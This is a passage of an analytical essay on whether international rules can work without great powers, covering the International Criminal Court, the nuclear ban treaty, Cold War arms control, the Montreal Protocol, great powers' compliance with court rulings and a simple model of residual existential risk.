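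### The International Criminal Court

Governments adopted the Rome Statute in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China voting against. It created a permanent court in The Hague to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court can try a crime committed on a member's territory even if the suspect's country never joined. The United States objected most to this power, because its soldiers serve in many member countries.

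The United States tried to weaken other states' support for the court, which it had not done with the mine ban. A 2002 law allows the president to use any necessary means to free Americans whom the court detains. The Bush administration asked governments to promise never to hand Americans over to the court, and in 2003 it suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not done so. About a hundred governments eventually made the promise. Others refused and went without the aid, and the court kept gaining members. By 2006 American officials were complaining that the cuts harmed U.S. military ties in Latin America and Africa, and the government began to waive them.

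This episode nearly refutes the claim that a rule fails for everyone when a great power opposes it, because some states accepted real losses to keep a rule that the United States was trying to undermine. But the United States also got much of what it wanted, since it obtained a hundred promises to protect its citizens.

The International Criminal Court has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. By the end of 2025 it had convicted fewer than a dozen people of the crimes it was set up to try, nearly all of them members of African militias and rebel groups. It has gained custody of a former head of state only when his country's new leaders wanted him gone. Ivory Coast handed over Laurent Gbagbo in 2011 after he lost a civil war, and the court later acquitted him. The Philippines arrested Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, after he fell out with his successor.

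Sitting leaders have mostly avoided arrest. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan visited several member states after the court issued a warrant for him in 2009, and none arrested him. Mongolia, a member that depends on Russia for fuel, welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024, eighteen months after the court had ordered his arrest. Hungary received Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025 despite a warrant against him, and announced that it was leaving the court. Warrants do restrict travel, however. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in 2023 because South Africa would have had a legal duty to arrest him. This was a real but small burden on the leader of a great power, and it did not change Russia's conduct of the war.

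Great powers have also found the court useful against others. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 it voted with Russia and China to refer Libya. According to a review in E-International Relations, Bower sees "mutual accommodation" here, a term from the political scientist David Bosco. Non-members influenced the court, but dealing with it also reduced their freedom to reject it. The court may have given up more than they did. In 2020 the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, who was investigating American forces in Afghanistan. The Biden administration lifted the sanctions the next year, and a few months later a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, set the American part of the investigation aside. He cited limited resources, which may have been true, but his decision was also the outcome the United States had wanted.

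The second Trump administration brought sanctions back after the court issued the warrant for Netanyahu. By the end of 2025 it had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors, including Khan. The sanctions freeze any assets these officials have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them. Banks and technology companies elsewhere often cut off sanctioned people too, because they can't risk losing access to the American market. Some judges could no longer use their credit cards or ordinary online services, and the court began to replace its Microsoft software. So far the sanctions have made the court unpleasant and expensive to run, but it has kept operating, and its judges kept the warrant in force through 2025.

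Even before these sanctions, Bower found that the court had changed behaviour less than the mine ban had. One reason he gives is that prosecuting officials and soldiers intrudes further on a state's sovereignty than taking away one type of weapon. The court also relies more on governments for help. States and campaigners can monitor mines largely by themselves, but the court needs governments' money, evidence and police, and powerful states can obstruct it by withholding them. Bower still concludes that going ahead without the great powers did no harm on balance in either case. That seems right for mines, because an exception for Korea would have invited every other government to ask for one. It is less clear for the court. With American help, it might have arrested more people, but it would probably never have investigated Americans.

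### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Supporters of a nuclear ban deliberately copied the landmine campaign. They emphasized the harm to civilians and negotiated at the UN General Assembly to avoid a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that forbids members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another state's. A nuclear-armed state may join if it first destroys its arsenal or agrees to a timetable for doing so. None has joined, and neither have allies that rely on American nuclear protection, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea.

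The United States, Britain and France said on the day the ban was adopted that they did not intend ever to join it. In 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and urged them to withdraw. None did, and the treaty took effect three months later. Pressure worked better on Sweden, which had voted for the text. It decided in 2019 not to sign, partly because it feared that signing would harm its military cooperation with NATO countries.

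The treaty is an extreme case of the selection effect. It has changed little among its members, because they had all already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa had built a nuclear arsenal and Kazakhstan had inherited one from the Soviet Union, but both had given up their weapons by the mid-1990s.

Supporters claim the treaty has had some influence on what the great powers say. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. The members' statement may have helped, but Russia's threats over Ukraine had given governments such as India's and China's their own reasons to object. The G20 declaration also didn't require any country to dismantle nuclear weapons.

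The great powers' behaviour has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. China's arsenal grew to about 600 by 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states continued to resist disarmament commitments in 2026 and spent more on their arsenals. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they would have built even more without the treaty, though it is possible.

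### Why the results may not carry over to existential risks

In his article *Norms Without the Great Powers*, which has the same title as the book, Bower calls landmines a hard case for his theory. They are a harder case than most subjects of international law because they concern how armies fight. But most armies had substitutes for mines, and no government thought its survival depended on mines until Russia's neighbours began to fear an invasion. Nuclear-armed states believe their weapons prevent their destruction. In terms of the earlier example, the harm they suffer from the stigma would have to be far greater than 4.

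Stigma from other states has not yet led any state to give up a weapon it still regarded as essential to its survival. South Africa dismantled a nuclear arsenal that it had built itself, but by then its government no longer thought it needed the bomb. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where they had fought South African forces, and the Soviet threat had faded.

Partial success is also worth less against an existential risk than against a harm like landmines. Each mine that Finland destroyed could no longer maim anyone, whatever Russia did with its own. But the 74 members of the nuclear ban have no warheads to give up, so even their full compliance would not reduce the number in the world.

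Stigma also depends on visible harm. The landmine campaign could show governments people who had lost their legs, and monitors could find new mines in the ground and identify who had made them. A laboratory engineering a pathogen leaves no victims until something goes wrong, and outsiders may not know it exists. Visible victims aren't always enough, since the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have campaigned for decades without persuading any nuclear power to disarm.

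The strategy looks more promising for a dangerous technology that great powers do not yet consider essential, because they have less reason to resist the stigma. It may also stop other states from acquiring the technology, which matters if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Middle powers that want limits on advanced AI would have to act before great powers consider it essential, or at least before other states acquire it. The mine ban entered into force about seven years after the campaign for it began, which was unusually fast.

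## When great powers accept limits on themselves

Great powers have mostly stayed outside the treaties that smaller states wrote without them, but they have accepted limits when a rival offered to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for four decades and still gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, most missile defences and a class of missiles. A state that can defy many small countries without serious harm may still have a lot to fear from a rival of equal power.

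### The repeated game

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to limit a weapon or build it. If both limit it, each gets *R*. If both build, each gets *P*, which is lower because both have spent money and neither is safer. A state that builds while its rival holds back gets *T*, the highest payoff, and its rival gets the lowest. In a single round, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get *P*, though both would prefer *R*.

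Rivals that expect to face each other for years can do better. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, but builds in every round after it discovers cheating. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. A government has a low *δ* if it expects to lose power soon or expects the agreement to collapse anyway.

A state that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every round. A state that cheats gets *T* for the *k* rounds before its rival finds out, then *P* in every round after that. Adding up the weighted payoffs, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

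*R* ≥ (1 − *δ*ᵏ)*T* + *δ*ᵏ*P*

which rearranges to

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right side is 0.5. The minimum *δ* is therefore 0.5 if the rival discovers cheating after one round, 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds, and 0.93 if it takes ten. A government with a *δ* of 0.6 would keep an agreement that exposed cheating in one round but break an otherwise identical one that took two. This is the main reason verification matters in arms control. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a very large *k*, because it stayed hidden for years under a treaty without inspectors.

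Strictly, *k* is the time until the rival responds, not just until it notices. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting cheats to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. There is some evidence for this. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

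But patience sometimes works better than the permanent retaliation in the model. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defence. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

Verification can make the inspected state less secure. An inspector who counts mobile missiles, for example, may also learn where to strike them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. When no arrangement does both, the two states build weapons even though both would be better off with an agreement.

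### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at nuclear arms control failed largely over who would have to give something up first. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only once this system was working.

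The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and settle the details of control later. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December 1946 the commission backed the American approach by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

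Each government had a reasonable objection to the other's proposal. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for hidden bombs. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) argues that neither superpower would have disarmed without absolute assurance that the other had done so, and that only a body able to verify and enforce disarmament, in effect a world state, could have provided that assurance.

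That argument applies much more to complete disarmament than to partial limits. Fifty hidden bombs could decide a war if both sides had otherwise disarmed, but would hardly matter if each side kept thousands. *T* is therefore much smaller for a partial limit, and the two sides can accept weaker verification. Later negotiators succeeded partly because they sought only partial limits.

Better verification might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. He may have preferred both countries having the bomb to neither having it while only the Americans knew how to make it. If so, *R* was lower than *P* for him, and no threat of retaliation could make a state keep an agreement it likes less than having no agreement.

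Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, quotes Baruch's speech and argues that states will protect humanity's survival only if they see it as part of their own national security. The Baruch Plan required the United States and the Soviet Union to take that view within a year of Hiroshima, and neither was convinced that the other's plan would keep it safe.

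### The test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958 but could not agree on verification. Instruments at the time could not easily distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

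The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came in between and brought the two superpowers closer to nuclear war than ever before. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the banned kinds of test from a distance, for instance by sampling the air for fallout, so *k* was short and nobody had to let inspectors in.

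The crisis probably helped by making unrestrained competition look more dangerous. If *P* falls from 1 to −3 in the earlier example, the *δ* needed when discovery takes two rounds falls from 0.71 to 0.5. But the superpowers had other reasons to sign. Scientists had found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's milk teeth, and parents were campaigning against the tests. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by accepting a ban than they would have two years earlier.

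In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control, even though these technical failures and human errors raised fears of an imminent attack. The Cuban Missile Crisis may have been different because Kennedy and Khrushchev had to manage the danger themselves, and because Kennedy announced the crisis on television on 22 October, about a week before it ended. The public often learned of false alarms only years later, if at all, and a close call that few people notice does little to change what a government thinks it has to lose.

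The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

### From SALT to New START

The superpowers then negotiated limits on the weapons themselves. These are the main treaties that took effect.

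| Treaty | In force | Main limit | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites and other remote means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites and other remote means |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001 |
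| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections and data exchanges |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Up to 18 inspections a year, until 2020 |

The Quincy Institute notes that arms control agreements between great powers were generally narrow, often covering a single type of weapon or delivery system, but had strong verification. Verification let each side trust that the other was complying and reduced the pressure to break the agreement first.

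Governments had motives besides mutual safety for signing arms control treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a mix of them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Missile defences threatened stability because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. But the United States was also unlikely to win a race to build defences, since the Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American system in 1969. The United States therefore gave up less than it appeared to, because Congress might have refused to fund the system anyway.

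The INF Treaty is better evidence of real sacrifice. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including the modern SS-20, which it had refused for years to give up, and the United States destroyed 846. In return, the Soviet Union got the removal of American missiles in West Germany that could reach its territory in minutes. The treaty shows that a great power will give up a valued weapon as part of a bargain, but not that other states can make it do so without offering something in return.

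A change of leader helped, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval such as a change of leadership can make arms control possible, because it leaves a rival unsure whether the state will behave as before. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. The INF Treaty looks like an agreement of the second type.

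The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. Treaties don't account for all of the decline. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed much of the reason and funding for the arsenals. In 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

### After New START

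New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. It suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never answered Russia's offer to keep observing the limits informally.

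The American objection was mainly about China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reports. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China therefore has less reason to accept a cap.

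Arms limits are harder to design for three countries than for two. Suppose the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insisted on as many as the United States. Both demands could be met only if China had none. Otherwise, one country would have to give up parity, or the three would have to limit something other than total numbers.

RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) predicted that the treaty's expiry would not set off an immediate arms race but would further erode transparency and regular dialogue. In the game's terms, *k* has grown longer. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile, which inspectors used to check. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks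 Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

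The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a small sign of movement: Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Xi may have left it out to be polite as host. Trump said the same morning that Chinese officials had answered his request for restraint by asking whether he would cut 2,000 weapons, so China had not clearly dropped the condition.

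### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer is the usual example of great powers accepting an expensive environmental rule. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years, but it began to support international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

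By then, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont had commercial reasons to support an international limit on CFCs. It expected the United States to regulate them whatever other countries did, and an international rule would bind its foreign competitors too. It also had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes, which cost more and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs.

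For the American government, the dilemma had almost disappeared. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring benefits worth trillions of dollars, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of roughly $21 billion. By its estimates, the United States would have gained even if it had acted alone. The payoff from defecting while others cooperated (*T*) was therefore lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation (*R*), and a state in that position has reason to keep its word without a threat of retaliation.

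Other powers took more persuading. The European Community, whose producers were less prepared, resisted deep cuts, and the original protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. China and India wanted cheap refrigerators and at first stayed out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out less attractive, and in 1990 they created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Later amendments turned the cuts into a full phase-out.

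The protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had reported ending production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The breach took years to discover, but scientists did not need access to Chinese factories because the gas drifted across the border.

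The Montreal Protocol is therefore weak evidence that a rule can hold against a great power's interests, but much better evidence that negotiators can help change those interests.

### Allison's claim about international courts

Great powers chose to join all these agreements. A court is a harder test, because it can rule against a state that never wanted the case heard. In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison claimed that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted a court ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. He was writing just before a tribunal ruled on China's claims in the South China Sea, and he correctly predicted that China would ignore the ruling.

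Taken literally, the claim looks false. In 1953 the International Court of Justice awarded Britain two groups of islets in the English Channel that France also claimed, and France accepted the loss. But France had agreed to let the court decide, and the islets were tiny. A defender of Allison could also say that France's acceptance shows it didn't think the ruling infringed its sovereignty, but this is circular in the same way as the acquiescence argument.

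*Can China Really Ignore International Law?*, an article in The National Interest by the political scientist Richard Heydarian, is the most direct reply to Allison. Heydarian argues that great powers often reject a case and then the verdict, but end up complying because defiance damages their reputation. He cites a study by the legal scholar Aloysius Llamzon, which found substantial though imperfect compliance with almost all of the International Court of Justice's decisions. That record reflects a selection effect, since many cases reach the court only because both states agreed to go there. Heydarian's example of India, which accepted a maritime boundary favouring Bangladesh, doesn't count against Allison either, because India is not a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

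#### Nicaragua v. United States

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for supporting the Contra rebels and mining its harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point and took no further part in the case. It then withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The court ruled against the United States in 1986, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that same year.

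Heydarian counts Nicaragua v. United States as a case of eventual compliance. Nicaragua had claimed $370.2 million in damages, and the United States later gave it a larger amount in aid under President Violeta Chamorro. But Chamorro had defeated the left-wing government that the Contras were fighting, as the United States had wanted, and Nicaragua depended on American aid when it dropped its claim in 1991. The money looks more like a reward for a change of government than compensation. The mining of Nicaragua's harbors did stop in 1984, but Congress had objected strongly before the court issued its first order, so domestic pressure is the better explanation.

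#### The South China Sea award

In July 2016 a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled for the Philippines on nearly every point. China had refused to take part and rejected the award, although the convention makes an award binding even on a party that stays away. Williams (2020), in *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*, observes that China still tried hard not to look like a lawbreaker. It published legal papers and lobbied other countries to agree that the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

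Williams also notes that China generally complies with World Trade Organization rulings against it, though critics say its compliance is often superficial. China evidently cares about its legal reputation, but not enough to give up waters it considers strategically important. Heydarian warned in 2016 of "huge costs" if China didn't change course. Ten years later, The Diplomat describes a new artificial island under construction at Antelope Reef and a clash in December 2025 in which Chinese vessels injured three Filipino fishermen. Any consequences China has faced have been too small to prevent the construction or the clash.

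#### The *Arctic Sunrise*

In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and detained the thirty people aboard after a protest at an oil platform. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered their release in November. Russia boycotted the hearing and denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction. But Russian courts had begun releasing the detainees on bail that month, parliament passed an amnesty in December, and Russia released the ship in 2014.

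Heydarian calls this informal compliance. The approaching Winter Olympics in Sochi are at least as good an explanation, since the same amnesty freed two members of the protest group Pussy Riot. Allison's statement that Russia refused to pay compensation is out of date. In 2019 Russia settled with the Netherlands for €2.7 million, about half of what an arbitral tribunal had awarded. It did so without accepting the tribunal's authority over it or giving up any of its claims in the Arctic.

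#### The Chagos Islands

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius before Mauritian independence and removed the inhabitants to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. In 2015 a tribunal ruled that Britain had broken the law of the sea by creating a marine reserve there, but Britain kept the reserve. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should hand the islands over as soon as possible. The opinion was not binding, and Britain rejected it.

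Britain then changed its position and entered talks in 2022. In May 2025 it signed a treaty that gave Mauritius sovereignty over the islands but left Britain in control of Diego Garcia for 99 years. Ministers argued that further legal rulings could threaten the base. The court could not enforce its opinion, but the opinion made Britain's hold on the islands look less secure, so the government thought it had more to gain from a deal. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence against Allison.

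The Chagos treaty is incomplete evidence because it is still not in force. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that the necessary British legislation failed to pass and that the United States withdrew its support during disputes with London over Greenland and over using Diego Garcia for attacks on Iran. *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands* (Melley, 2026) quotes the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, as saying in September 2026 that the deal "can't go ahead without American support". In November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Legal pressure led Britain, a permanent member of the Security Council but a much weaker power than the United States,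 to agree to the transfer, but the United States then stopped it.

Allison's claim is too absolute, but the exceptions involved only small concessions. France lost some rocks, Russia paid a small sum and Britain would keep the base. The three strongest military powers are also becoming more openly hostile to international courts. In their Shenzhen declaration, they called state consent and officials' immunity "of paramount importance" and said that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", as Croucher (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

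### What makes a great power more willing

A great power's tolerance for limits can change. A crisis lowers *P* by making unrestrained competition look worse, and cheap verification lowers *k*. Domestic pressure and falling costs lower *T*, what a government gains by cheating. In the earlier example, cutting *T* from 5 to 4 lowers the required *δ* from 0.71 to 0.58 when discovery takes two rounds. Supporters of a rule can bring about some of these changes more easily than others.

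Nobody can responsibly create a crisis to bring about agreement, and with existential risks, a disaster that persuades everyone to act might leave no chance to do so. But governments can have a draft treaty ready. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963 because they had already argued over its contents for five years. Governments also don't have to wait for relations to improve, since an analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

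Deliberate effort can improve verification. After talks in 1958 showed how little anyone knew about detecting underground nuclear tests, the United States funded years of seismology research. A global monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But how much a new technology helps verification depends on the technology. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) asks whether it helps states observe each other from outside, whether an inspected state can control what it reveals, and whether it makes weapons easier to hide. Drones, for example, could check an agreed site cheaply but might also collect military secrets on the way, and inspections of AI data centres could raise a similar problem.

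Campaigners can put pressure on a democratic government, as the parents who protested against fallout did, but they have far less room to do so in China or Russia. Domestic politics can also work against a treaty. American presidents need the approval of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and the Senate never voted on the 1979 SALT II agreement after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Governments can lower costs by paying for research into substitutes, or by making regulation look likely. DuPont largely stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected new rules, and resumed in 1986, when it expected them again. This approach works best for products that have a substitute and less well for weapons, because what a state loses by giving up a weapon depends largely on what a rival keeps.

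Events elsewhere can also reverse progress on any of these. New START's verification methods had been tested, and by 2026 its limits required no further cuts. It still lapsed, because the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal had changed what each side expected to gain from restraint.

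## How much existential risk remains when great powers are exempt

Great powers sometimes accept limits on themselves, but they also refuse them, break them or let them lapse. A rule that binds only the other states can still make the world safer, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much.

Let *g* be the share of a risk that exempt great powers cause, and *e* the fraction of everyone else's share that a rule removes. The remaining risk is then

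1 − (1 − *g*)*e*

Suppose a rule halves the danger from every state it binds, so that *e* is 0.5. If great powers cause 20 per cent of the risk, 60 per cent of the original risk remains. If they cause 90 per cent, 95 per cent remains. Even a perfect rule, with *e* at 1, can't bring the remaining risk below *g*, the share that great powers cause. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has reliably measured *g* for any existential risk.

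A small concession from the great powers can reduce the total risk by more than a large one from everyone else. If the great powers' share of the risk, *g*, is 0.9, cutting that share by a tenth would remove 9 per cent of the total, while halving everyone else's share would remove only 5 per cent. If *g* is 0.2, eliminating the great powers' whole share would remove 20 per cent, while halving everyone else's would remove 40 per cent. Negotiators therefore need some idea of *g* before they decide whether to weaken a rule to bring a great power in.

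There are reasons to think *g* is high for several risks. Thomson (2023), a former British diplomat, said in a speech that a very small number of great powers controlled most current and near-future existential risk. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, examined eight leading states and found that only China, Russia and the United States could threaten humanity's existence through nuclear war, climate change or AI, according to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute that reprints his abstracts.

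But Thomson gave a practitioner's judgement, and Sears looked at what states could do rather than how likely they were to do it. Sears also defined a great power as a state able to threaten humanity's existence, so his great powers account for much of the danger almost by definition.

The formula also assumes that the shares add up and don't affect each other, though in practice they often do. When some countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions, polluting industries may move to countries that don't. The economist Scott Barrett calls this leakage in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If a quarter of what the members cut reappears elsewhere, the remaining risk in the first example rises from 60 to 70 per cent. Cuts by members can also lower the risk from great powers. A state that never builds a nuclear weapon can't start a nuclear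 war that draws in a great-power ally, so non-proliferation may reduce the great powers' share too.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

For some dangers, adding up shares is the wrong method. Protection from a global danger is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions, and described two other possibilities. The amount may equal the smallest contribution, as with a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, or it may equal the largest.

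Suppose four countries try to prevent a disaster, and their efforts are 10, 8, 8 and 6 out of 10. The strongest country, whose effort was 10, then stops.

| Safety depends on | Before | After the strongest country stops |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | 32 out of 40 | 22 out of 40 |
| The weakest effort | 6 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |
| The best single effort | 10 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

When safety depends on countries' combined efforts, a great power's refusal to take part reduces safety in proportion to that power's size. When safety depends on the weakest effort, the refusal removes everyone's protection, but so would a refusal by the smallest country. When the best single effort is enough, the refusal hardly matters as long as another country is nearly as capable.

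Hirshleifer found that communities tend to underprovide a public good least when the outcome depends on the weakest effort, more when it depends on the sum of efforts, and most when it depends on the best effort. A country that knows its own negligence would ruin everyone's protection can't leave the work to others. When one good effort is enough, each country can hope that another will make it.

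This would be encouraging for existential risk if countries trusted each other to do their part. Barrett is less hopeful about defence against bioterrorism, which he also classes as a weakest-link problem. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from its precautions, and it can't rely on others to stop an attack. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

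### Nuclear arsenals, engineered pandemics and asteroids

Few real dangers fit only one of these cases, because whose refusal would be fatal can depend on the goal or on how a disaster might start.

| Risk | What safety depends on | Whose refusal is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war on an extinction scale | Mainly the sum of arsenal cuts | The United States or Russia |
| Nuclear weapons, if the goal is abolition | The weakest effort | Any nuclear-armed state |
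| Engineered pandemics, if deliberate | The weakest effort | Any state where attackers could work |
| Asteroid impact | The best single effort | Nobody's, unless only one state can deflect the asteroid |

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) writes that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct. The main route would be a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, so the number of weapons matters. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) judge that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be unlikely to cause a winter severe enough for extinction. The United States and Russia own most of the world's warheads, and if either refuses to cut deeply, its arsenal alone may still be large enough for a war that might cause extinction. The Non-Proliferation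 Treaty may have prevented many new arsenals, but it left in place the American and Russian ones, which posed most of the extinction-scale danger.

Thomson argues that no country will give up its nuclear weapons if even one other keeps them, so North Korea could block complete disarmament as surely as the United States could. This is too strong, since South Africa disarmed while other countries kept their weapons, but it is hard to imagine the United States or Russia scrapping its last warheads while any rival kept some.

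When the danger of an engineered pandemic comes from people who can choose where to work, the risk depends on the country with the weakest controls, because a group that can't operate in a strictly regulated country can move to a lax one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version, in which a biological technology is so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent misuse.

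Laboratory accidents don't move across borders in this way. If fifty countries run equal risks of an accidental release and forty-eight of them make their laboratories perfectly safe, only 4 per cent of the accident risk remains. A biosafety treaty without two great powers could therefore do a lot of good, unless those powers ran most of the risky research.

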